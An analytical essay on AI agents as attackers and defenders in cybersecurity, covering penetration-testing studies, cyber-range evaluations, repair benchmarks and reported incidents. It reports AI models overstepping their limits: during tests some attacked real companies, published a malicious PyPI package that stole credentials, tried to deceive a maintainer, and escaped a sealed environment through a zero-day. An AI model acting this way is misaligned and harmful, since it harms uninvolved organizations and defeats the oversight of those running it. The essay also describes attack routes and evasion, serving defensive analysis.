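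The model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for a free number and tried several ways of getting money to buy one. When those attempts failed, it found an email provider it could use. Then it published a malicious package under the missing name. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it.

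One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package copied the company's credentials and sent them to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up. The model then used them to get into more of the company's systems. Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Because the scanner's job was to run unknown software, the damage depended on which credentials the scanner could reach.

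In the remaining run, an unreleased research model could not reach its target and scanned roughly 9,000 others on the internet. It compromised one company's application by basic methods, including SQL injection and reading credentials from an exposed debug page, which shows programmers a program's internal details. Later it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The other targets may also have been vulnerable, since the model had little reason to keep looking after it got in. The run shows that an attacker willing to accept any target depends little on any particular company making a mistake.

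Anthropic describes the methods as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints (addresses where a program answers requests without requiring a login). It says Claude neither found nor exploited any complex vulnerability. Code scanning would have helped against some of these methods, because SQL injection relies on a flaw in code and a missing login check can be a code flaw too. Scanning would not have changed a weak password or hidden the debug page.

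The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had noticed nothing. The earliest incidents dated from April, so an intrusion may have gone undetected for about three months.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how hard it is for Claude to break into a company. In two of the three incidents, the model turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. When the simulated target works, the model has little reason to look elsewhere.

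### AI and professionals on a university network

The incidents at Anthropic were accidents, so they did not include a fair comparison with human attackers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports one. A Stanford-led team had ten security professionals and several AI agents search a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in real use. Each professional worked for up to ten hours.

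The team also built its own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among other models, which can run in parallel, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. This setup keeps the models organized over many hours but doesn't add to their knowledge of security. The better of two versions used Claude Sonnet 4 for the hands-on work. It submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid (82%), and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

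The paper lists every finding by title, which is enough for an approximate sorting of the nine.

| What ARTEMIS found | Type of weakness |
| --- | --- |
| A user directory that anyone could read without logging in, with a credential exposed | Setting |
| A shared folder whose write access allowed a lasting backdoor with root access | Setting |
| A file server open to anonymous users and already hosting malware | Setting |
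| A smart-light controller with unprotected settings | Setting |
| A room-monitoring system with unprotected settings | Setting |
| Server-management systems with a default password or none | Credential |
| Network devices that still accepted a default access phrase | Credential |
| Outdated remote-login software on research servers | Flaw in code, already known |
| Name servers that an attacker could feed false addresses | Flaw in code or setting |

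Seven of the nine routes would still exist if every program on the network had flawless code. The outdated login software did have flaws, but they were already known, so the university needed to update the software and didn't need an AI to find them.

The scores suggest that ARTEMIS also got further with the seven. Each finding has one score for how hard it is to detect and another for how hard it is to exploit. A tester who exploits a weakness earns both. A tester who only confirms that it exists earns the detection score minus a fifth of the exploitation score. The detection scores of ARTEMIS's nine findings add up to 24. The exploitation scores add up to 20 for the seven settings and credentials and 14 for the other two. If ARTEMIS exploited the seven and only confirmed the two, its complexity score should be

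24 + 20 − 0.2 × 14 = 41.2,

which is exactly the published figure. Some other combinations would give the same total, so this is an inference, but the professionals' findings of outdated software also seem to have scored as confirmed only.

ARTEMIS missed some code flaws that people found, including an SQL injection flaw, discovered by one professional, that exposed users' credentials. Afterward, the researchers gave the other version of ARTEMIS, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, hints of varying detail about this flaw and three others. It found the SQL injection only with the most detailed hint. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent struggled to recognize where a flaw might be but could usually do the technical work after that. These were 2025 models, and Mythos Preview's results with source code suggest that recognizing flaws has since become much less of an obstacle.

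The agents were already more thorough than the professionals at following up on some easy openings. An old Dell server-management device had an encrypted web page so outdated that modern browsers refused to load it, and the professionals who tried it gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS fetched the page with a command-line tool set to ignore the certificate problem, then logged in with the factory password. The agents could also investigate several machines at once, while one professional noted a promising server and never went back to it.

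Some of the university's devices still had default passwords, even though its rules called for monthly vulnerability scans, deadlines for fixing what the scans found, and strict patching.

The rules of the experiment limited which routes the testers could take. Everyone received an account with a student's access rights, so nobody had to steal a first login to use the internal network. The researchers banned phishing and other social engineering, so the results don't show whether the agents would otherwise have tried to deceive employees. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through some actions they would normally have blocked. The ranking included only ten professionals, too few to show that ARTEMIS is better than the typical expert. The ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour and did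 better than half of the professionals.

### A simulated company with weaknesses built in

AISI tests models on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, so that it can control which weaknesses they contain. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and has a built-in 32-step route to a full takeover. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole route, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, human professionals need about 20 hours to complete the route.

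AI attackers improved quickly. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the success rate, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to get through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results show that a model can find a long chain of weaknesses and follow it to the end. They provide less evidence about whether a model can break into a network, since AISI described the result as applying to attacks where someone already has access to the network. They also can't show what a model would do if the designers had not left a route for it.

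### A hardened network with no planted way in

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, comes closer to answering that. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion, failed in every attempt.

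*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a company with separate account systems for its offices, its administrators and its research. Administrators do sensitive work only from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and automatic protection runs on the computers. A model starts on a machine that can connect to the network, but it has no login for the company's accounts, and no credentials have been left exposed for it to find. It has to obtain a credential, the password hash of the research network's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and in Windows networks an intruder can often log in with the hash alone.

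The models received the goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired the tools they needed. Their work drew on cryptography, operating system internals, and the protocols computers use to communicate. AISI had not seen this kind of behavior in any of its earlier ranges. Such research can uncover a flaw in a program or a way to combine features that each work as designed. A code scan is much more likely to help with the flaw.

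The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6.2 Astra it took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which is less than half as much and would not deter any serious attacker. Both costs are below the $700 or so that brokers charge for access to a company's network, but the models started with a connection to the network, which is what a broker's customer pays for.

The network was easier to attack than AISI intended. A wrong setting in its router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could reach protected services and the servers that check logins without first breaking into the outer machines. This was an ordinary misconfiguration, much like the one in Anthropic's tests, in a network that specialists had designed to be secure. We can't tell from these runs how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

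AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. It disabled a Windows feature that makes stored credentials harder to steal, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The software had no patches from September 2026 onward. Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. A real company of this kind might have staff or an AI watching for alerts, and 15 hours would give them time to cut off the intruder. In Zero Energy, the models could make any number of suspicious connections unless the automatic protection stopped them.

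Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some evidence that watchful defenders would matter. In its tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51%. If those tasks are a good measure, the newer model is somewhat better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

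Irregular also saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" can mean different things and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a careful company would have. But it does mean that AISI's result doesn't show that the model can get into every system.

Zero Energy also has fewer easy routes in than most companies, because it has no help desk or other employees to deceive, no cloud accounts and no forgotten old machines. Zorz notes that most organizations rely on cloud services for logins and security, so a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today.

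### How Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security startup, entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic sells some of the strongest models for finding software flaws.

The startup Cathedral says its AI agents exploited vulnerabilities in business software that Anthropic used (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, other companies made this software for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages on Slack.

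Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to some information in its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said the agents did not reach its source code, model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. However, Abdullahi reports that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said its monitoring detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

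The companies disagree about what the intrusion means and whether it was proper. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Each has a reason to favor its own account, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. But they agree that the agents got in and saw internal data.

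Here the agents did use flaws in code, so in principle code scanning could have stopped them. But the flaws were in suppliers' code, so Anthropic could not have found them by scanning its own programs, and it would have needed the suppliers to fix them. How much an intruder then gets depends partly on what the customer has connected to the supplier's software. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva.

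### Easy openings and original research

These cases are consistent with models using an easy opening when they have one, and the strongest models otherwise researching a new one. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's agents, which did both. They used a zero-day to leave their sealed test environment and further flaws to enter Hugging Face, but then spread mostly with keys and access rights. Claude models in Anthropic's tests had an open connection to the internet, so they didn't need a zero-day to get out.

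Trying a default password takes a model seconds, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours for its research on Zero Energy. An attacker who wants results has no reason to do hours of research before checking the passwords. Human attackers behave the same way, including the one behind the FortiGate campaign, who usually moved on when a target required a working exploit.

However, many of the models may have used easy openings because they couldn't do anything harder. ARTEMIS ran on 2025 models that had trouble recognizing flaws even with hints, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. Mythos 5 is more informative because it belongs to a family of models that are very good at finding flaws. It still published a malicious package in one test and tried to deceive a volunteer maintainer in another. But deception may have been the easiest route it had left, since the permitted methods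 had failed.

These cases can't provide percentages like Verizon's or Mandiant's because the testers decided which routes were open. ARTEMIS could not deceive anyone, Zero Energy had no one to deceive, and Cathedral's agents went after one company their owner had picked. People also gave the models their goals. An AI with its own reasons to break in might care much more about staying hidden, and would then prefer a stolen login to a quicker exploit that sets off alarms.

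The known cases may also be unrepresentative because someone had to notice them. Anthropic found its three incidents by reading its own models' transcripts, but a victim of a criminal's AI cannot read that AI's transcripts. If an AI logs in with a valid password and copies a few files, the attack could easily be recorded as an ordinary credential theft, or not at all.

A more direct test would put the same model on two copies of a network that differ only in whether one machine still has its factory password, with defenders watching both. If the model used the password whenever it was there and succeeded through research whenever it was not, removing the password would make the attack somewhat slower and more expensive but would not stop it. If defenders caught the model more often when it had to do research, the $168 would greatly understate the value of removing the password.

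## Can defending AIs find and close these gaps?

Defending AIs can check more than code. An AI that can read a program can also read a list of permissions, test a leaked key or attack its own company's network every night. Many of the intruders described so far used something that anyone could have noticed by looking, such as a default password or a key with too many rights, and looking takes less work with AI. This is the best answer to the worry that code scanning leaves too many ways in. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI can find these gaps. Closing them is harder, because the defender must also have authority to change a live system and know what its owner wants.

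### Checks that go beyond code

Suppose Tern gives a defending AI access to its repository and its cloud control panel.

The AI can start with the settings files in the repository. A rule-based scanner like Checkov checks each file against hundreds of fixed rules, such as "disks must be encrypted", and lists the failures. The AI can then work out which failures matter and how an attacker could combine them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine UK government organizations tried this kind of search on their public repositories. One team first ran ordinary scanners for secrets, settings and code, then had AI agents check the results against the source and link them into attack paths.

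The nine organizations found 407 weaknesses in code and settings, and paid £13,000 in model fees, about £32 per weakness. They fixed all the critical ones. One critical weakness was in a file that lists the steps GitHub runs automatically when someone comments on a proposed change. A stranger could post a comment containing commands, and GitHub's machine would run them, which could expose the keys stored there. GitHub normally restricts changes proposed by strangers, but that protection did not apply to comments.

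Tern's public backup folder would not show up in such a search, because a programmer opened it through the control panel. To catch it, the AI has to ask the cloud provider for the folder's current setting and compare it with a rule, such as "nothing that contains patient data is public". It can repeat this every hour. In a large company the facts are more scattered. Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg (2026), in *Open Security Benchmark*, point out that one employee may have records in a personnel system, a login service and several clouds, and that matching these records is hard and often unsolved. Their benchmark tests how well AI agents answer security questions about such records. It uses invented companies because real ones keep this information private, and so far it covers finding problems but not fixing them.

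Exposed secrets are easier, because the defender can test whether a key works. That test helps rule out false alarms from scanners. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran three pattern-matching scanners over 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects. The scanner with the fewest alarms raised ten, all of them false. Six came from a documentation template with the words "username" and "password" in place of real ones. Language models can search too, but they miss some secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) listed 194 credentials from the browser code of 113 business applications, and 27 of those credentials were found only by hand.

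A defending AI can also compute attack paths like the one from Tern's support worker to its administrator, which helps it work out what the owner wants. Perhaps nobody at Tern remembers whether the text-message program is supposed to read the whole key store, but everyone would agree that a support worker should not be able to become administrator. Tern can state that rule once, and whenever a new path breaks it, the AI can look for a link in the path to remove.

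Penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's permission, goes further by trying the path. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, proposes that defensive AI agents repeatedly test exploits against real systems until only the real problems remain. The essay offers no measurements, but the cost looks manageable. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS costs $18 an hour, so a ten-hour test every month would cost $2,160 a year. The owner would have to watch the agent, since Claude models entered the systems of three real companies during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

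A company can make its keys expire quickly instead of hunting for leaked ones. A program proves to the cloud provider which machine it is running on, receives a credential that works for perhaps 15 minutes, and asks for another when it expires. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI agent security, recommends short-lived secrets for agents too. GitGuardian found that most keys leaked in 2022 still worked four years later. If those keys had lasted 15 minutes, almost anyone who found them would have been too late to use them. Expiry protects much less against an intruder who is already on the machine, as OpenAI's agents were at Hugging Face, because the intruder can keep asking for new credentials.

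### How often AI repairs are right

In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) gave three AI models 70 faulty settings files to repair. A repair counted as successful if the file was still readable, the scanner's original warning was gone and no new warning had appeared. With one attempt, the models succeeded in 32% to 50% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. When the software sent the scanner's results back to the model and allowed up to two more attempts, the success rate rose to between 68% and 92%.

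In one case, a file created a server without encrypting its disk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the server's public internet address instead of encrypting the disk. This might have cut the server off from its users, even though it looks like a security improvement. The model encrypted the disk after seeing that the warning was still there.

Even a repair that clears the scanner's warning may leave the weakness in place. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 83.3% of them cleared the warning. The researchers then tried to compare what each file would build before and after the repair, but for files from real projects they could do this in only 14 cases. Human reviewers judged that in 10 of the 14 the warning had gone but the weakness remained. Typically, the model had rewritten the file so that the scanner's rule no longer matched it,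 but had left in place a permission that covered everything. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar rates.

The sample is small, the models are now old, and the instructions didn't explain what each rule was for. But Chauhan's results rely on the same scanner, Checkov, so some of the repairs that passed may have been of this kind, and 68% to 92% could be too high. Results also depend on the choice of scanner. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had Claude Opus 4 write cloud settings from scratch, with detailed security instructions. The pass rate was 92.5% with one scanner and 23.1% with Checkov.

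A stricter method is to have the owner list requests that the system must allow or refuse, then check the repaired permissions against the list by mathematical proof. Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) tested this in *CloudFix* on 282 faulty sets of permissions that people had posted in an Amazon support forum. Their software identifies the rule responsible for each wrong answer, a language model rewrites the permissions, and a logic solver checks the result. Their method fully repaired 84% of the cases with 10 listed requests, 54.3% with 30, and 2.5% with 50.

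Today's models would probably do much better on the long lists, since Hall and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card. But a better model would still need the list, because the proof covers only the requests on it. If Tern forgets to list "the mailing firm reads the dentists' notes" as something to refuse, the repaired permissions could still allow it. Hall and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the requests from people's plain descriptions of what they wanted. This worked fairly well for ten cases, but GPT-5 was also given the corrected permissions.

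AI has also repaired settings on running machines. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to repair Linux test servers that failed roughly 25, 80 or 250 checks from a US military security standard. One agent proposes a fix, two others review it for quality and side effects, and the first then makes the change and scans the machine again. With the best combination of model and server, the agents fixed 73% of the failures. The system does not change disk partitions, because a mistake there can destroy data or stop the machine from starting. A passing scan doesn't show that a server can still do its job, and the team leaves reviews that consider each server's own software to future work.

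These experiments suggest that near-peer AIs may do almost as well as stronger ones at this kind of defense. In Chauhan's tests, an openly available model that could see the scanner's results did better than the strongest commercial model did without them, at a twelfth of the cost per successful repair. Hamara and colleagues found that a model with about 400 billion parameters did worse than one with 21 billion on two of three servers. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre likewise reports that many near-frontier models scan code about as well as frontier ones if people organize the work well. The difficulty is that the AI may not be able to find out what it needs to know, and its owner may not let it make the necessary changes.

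### Why a setting can be harder to fix than a bug

A defending AI can scan Firefox's public code without asking anyone, but it needs a login from Tern to check Tern's settings, and that login must allow changes if the AI is to fix them. This makes the AI's account a target. An AI with permission to correct every setting at Tern would be a sixth powerful account on the company's list, and an intruder who took it over would not need any of the other five. Tern can reduce the risk by giving the AI read-only access and having a person make the changes, though fixes would take longer.

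The AI also has to tell whether a setting is a mistake or a deliberate choice. *JAF* (2026), which describes AI agents that sort cloud misconfigurations, concludes that this takes both knowledge of the software and careful reasoning about the local situation.

A program's source code often shows which permissions it needs. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications built for Amazon's cloud. Their tool uses ordinary program analysis, not AI. It lists every call each function makes to a cloud service, looks up the permissions those calls need, and compares them with the permissions the developer granted. In one task-list application, five functions shared the same six permissions although each needed only one, so the function that displays tasks could also delete them. Giving each function only the permission it uses would cut the grants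 from 30 to 5.

Of the 789 applications, 47.7% had permissions they didn't need. The average application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. The average is so high largely because some developers used a wildcard, a single symbol that grants every action on a service or on all services. More worryingly, 18.8% of applications had unnecessary permissions that could help an intruder gain further rights and spread the intrusion.

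So a defending AI could safely propose many of these cuts. But the method relies on source code, so it cannot determine what a person, such as Tern's office manager, needs. It also doesn't check whether the program should be making the calls it makes.

Settings also change over time. Staff add programs and keys, and the standards change too. The military standard in Hamara's tests gets an update every quarter, and each update can undo earlier work. Hamara and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping one server compliant by hand takes about 16 hours a year. Cloud providers also change what a permission covers. Amazon meant a ready-made set of permissions to let its support service see only descriptions of stored files. In December 2021, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, it accidentally added the right to read the files themselves, which changed the setting for customers who had changed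 nothing. AI could help a great deal with such changes, since it can run the same check every hour.

A defending AI helps less with owners' fear of breaking things, which already keeps them from canceling old keys. A cautious owner will want a person to approve each change, and approvals may be slow because that person has other work.

### One patch and 10,000 settings

The example below compares a flaw in a shared library, a piece of code that 10,000 organizations use, with an overly powerful key that each of those organizations has created for itself. The hours are invented, but they show where the work is.

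Suppose it takes 100 hours to find the flaw, write a patch and test it, and each organization then spends one hour installing it. The total is

100 + 10,000 × 1 = 10,100 hours.

For the keys, suppose each organization spends one hour finding the problem, four working out which programs depend on the key, and one making the change. The total is

10,000 × (1 + 4 + 1) = 60,000 hours.

Fixing the settings takes about six times as much work as the patch. If the library updates itself, as browsers usually do, the patch takes only the first 100 hours, and fixing the settings takes 600 times as much work. So the advantage of a patch depends mostly on how it reaches its users.

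AI could do much of the 60,000 hours of work, but it would make some mistakes. If it corrected each organization's key without human review and was right 92% of the time, Chauhan's best result, 800 of the 10,000 organizations would be left with a wrong repair. A bad patch would affect all 10,000, but any of them could discover it and the maintainer could then fix it for everyone. The 800 wrong repairs would each have to be found and fixed separately.

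Most organizations do not patch everything quickly. In 2025, organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's exploited list, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. One reason is that the median organization had 50% more of these flaws to fix. The figures come from about 13,000 organizations, according to Help Net Security. If the 26% applied to the imaginary library, 7,400 of the 10,000 organizations would still have the flaw somewhere.

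Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon, counts each copy of a flaw on each machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these copies were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Organizations closed more copies than ever, but the total grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Verizon suggests there may be a limit to how fast any process can go if people have to sort the reports, approve the changes and wait for a scheduled time to make them. Abbasi proposes automatic repair, which Qualys has a commercial interest in promoting. The same human steps also delay changes to settings.

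The contrast between bugs and settings is therefore one of degree, and it depends partly on how much someone has to investigate before making a change. Turning on MFA is nearly always right, but narrowing a permission requires finding out who uses it. That may help explain why suppliers fixed half of their MFA problems within a month, no slower than patching, but took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and wrong permissions. Even so, 37% of organizations had at least one cloud administrator account with MFA disabled, according to Verizon's full report, as cited in Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026).

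Schneier and Raghavan classify software flaws in a way that helps here, by how hard they are to find, to confirm and to patch.

| Finding the flaw | Confirming it | Patching it | Their examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | – |
| Hard | Easy | Easy | Ordinary web applications hosted in the cloud |
| Easy | Fairly easy | Hard or impossible | Internet-connected appliances, industrial equipment |
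| Easy, in the code | Hard | – | Cloud platforms made of thousands of interacting services |

They expect defense to win eventually where flaws are easy to confirm and patch, such as in phones, browsers and major internet services. They recommend a restrictive firewall around equipment that nobody can patch, and least privilege for large interconnected systems. Both remedies consist of settings and access rights, which code scanning does not check, so they rely on owners to get these right for the code flaws that are hardest to confirm or patch.

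Excessive permissions would fit best in the last row. They are easy to find in a list and usually take seconds to change, but it is hard to confirm that a given permission is a mistake.

### Changing the default

A default is the setting that applies if nobody chooses one. A supplier that changes a default can make 10,000 separate corrections unnecessary. Storage that is private by default protects every customer who never thinks about the setting, and compulsory MFA protects even those who would have preferred to leave it off.

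The possible gain is large. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), 43.9% of the incidents the security company handled in 2025 involved a valid account without MFA, more than any other way in. Mandiant's share for stolen credentials was only 9%, so the figure depends heavily on whose customers are in the sample and how investigators label cases. Requiring MFA also wouldn't necessarily prevent all of these incidents, because attackers with a password could still get around it by stealing a session token or calling the help desk.

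Evidence that new defaults work comes mostly from history. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026) recalls that Unix computers once came with many network services switched on, often with root access, and that anyone on the same network could use them. Firewalls that were on by default ended much of that. Browser makers removed plug-ins such as Java and Flash, which criminals had exploited on a large scale. Large American retailers kept losing card numbers to intruders until chip cards and encrypted payment terminals made the stolen data far less useful.

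Elze argues that each attack faded because it was no longer worthwhile for attackers, not because defenders responded faster. But attackers switched to other methods, such as abusing macros in office documents and other ordinary features that businesses could not easily give up. The history supports the claim that a changed default can nearly eliminate one kind of attack, but it doesn't show how far the total number of break-ins fell.

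Defaults also take time to reach existing customers, as Snowflake's two-year changeover to compulsory MFA showed.

At Tern, better defaults would have fixed only some of the problems. Compulsory MFA would have stopped the password guesser. A rule that closes public folders again after an hour would have protected the backups. Making storage private by default would not have, because the folder was private until a programmer deliberately opened it. No default could have given the mailing firm's key the right permissions, since only Tern knew what the firm needed. A key that starts with no permissions would at least have forced the programmer to choose, but a programmer in a hurry might still have chosen full control.

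### Hugging Face's AI response

If some gaps stay open, the defender can still try to catch whoever uses them. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best example of AI doing this against an AI attacker.

Hugging Face collects records of activity on its systems, and a language model sorts these to separate real warnings from everyday noise. The company says that several signals together led it to the intrusion. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on Thursday, July 16, and said it had discovered it earlier that week. Before the discovery, the agents had spent the weekend moving between the company's clusters, and they had needed less than 13 hours to become administrators. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. AI detection worked, but not fast enough to keep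 the intruders from getting wide access.

The company then used AI agents to work out what the intruders had done. The agents took the full log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its staff could then close the entry points, rebuild the affected machines and replace the exposed credentials.

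Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. The attacking agents, meanwhile, had been running with some of their safeguards switched off.

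A defender may therefore have a model as strong as the attacker's but be unable to use it during an attack. Providers can reduce this problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does with its levels of access. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. Few companies of Tern's size could do that, so Tern would probably have to rely on its cloud provider or on a security firm that had prepared.

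## How far does this weaken the case that near-peer AIs could shut out a stronger one?

At Hugging Face, AI helped staff discover the intruders, but only after the intruders had become administrators of several clusters. Near-peer AIs facing a stronger attacker would have to do better, and how much better depends on what "shutting it out" means. Three claims are easy to run together:

1. Near-peer AIs find most of the software flaws that the leading AI finds.
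2. Near-peer AIs keep the leading AI from getting a foothold through software flaws.
3. Near-peer AIs keep the leading AI from getting any foothold at all.

Most of the published evidence is about finding flaws, but the argument about break-ins depends on something close to the claim about footholds of every kind. Buterin's version depends on that claim only for critical systems.

### From finding flaws to keeping an attacker out

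Cheap models are good at finding known flaws again. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on the code behind 95 real vulnerabilities that the security company Aisle had found with AI. The best model found 65 of them, and all ten together found 84. But the researchers, who work for Aisle, told the models which files to examine, which removes much of the difficulty. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that five other models all missed two of the flaws Anthropic had publicized for Mythos Preview without "extremely revealing hints".

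In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the harder task of searching twelve core components of Windows without source code or any hint of where to look. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 different bugs. The other leading closed models found as few as 25, and three models with downloadable weights found 13 to 19 each. The models that missed a bug had often looked in the right place. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown flaw, another model had already inspected the same function and never reported a bug there. More time did not close the gap either, as GPT-6 Sol found 43 new bugs in the last third of its budget, while Grok 4.7 found one.

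So "near-peer" can cover large differences. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model it had tested by June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. That is a lag of only four months, but the models Kim and colleagues compared differed several-fold at the same time.

Defenders can catch many more flaws by pooling their findings. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), 24 setups with different models found 265 confirmed security flaws over two runs each, and the best setup found 160 of them. Pooling helps less when all the models miss the same flaws. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested six systems on 132 flaws in business logic, the rules about who may do what and in which order. All six missed the same 69. An attacker able to find some of those 69 would know about flaws that defenders using these systems had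 missed, even after pooling their findings.

Finding every flaw in a system does not keep attackers out until someone repairs the flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by May 22, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them was now the bottleneck. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes figures from the same day for open-source software, where 1,596 vulnerabilities had been disclosed and 97 (about 6%) were known to be patched. Many of the reports were recent, so the share has probably risen since. But an attacker who found the same flaws that spring would have had time to use them.

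Even if near-peers found every flaw and every owner installed every patch within an hour, the passwords that opened 600 firewalls would still work, and so would a phone call to a help desk. Near-peer AIs can find many of these openings too, but the owner still has to act, and better bug-finding would not make that happen sooner. According to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), owners took a median of 94 days to deal with secrets leaked on GitHub.

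### The chance of at least one opening

An attacker who will accept any victim needs only one opening somewhere. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shortage of skilled labor used to limit attackers to a few valuable targets or to crude mass attacks. AI agents can tailor attacks to thousands of targets and profit even if very few succeed.

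The following illustration uses invented probabilities. Let *N* be the number of organizations an attacker can try, and let *q* now stand for the chance that any one of them has a usable opening at a given moment. Each is shut with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them are shut with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance of at least one opening is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

| Targets | Chance that each is open | Expected number open | Chance that at least one is open |
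| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 organizations | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 9,000 organizations | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 59% |
| 50 critical sites | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 39.5% |

Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets when it could not reach its own target. If all of them became ten times safer, going from the first row to the second, the attacker would still have a better than even chance of finding an opening. For the 50 critical sites, keeping the chance that any of them is open below 1% would require each site's chance of being open to be no more than about 1 in 5,000. That is demanding, but 50 well-funded owners might manage it.

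The table describes a single moment, but an attacker can try again later. If openings last about three months, roughly as long as the leaked GitHub secrets did, each site gives the attacker about four new chances a year. The chance of finding at least one of the 50 critical sites open during the year is then 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%.

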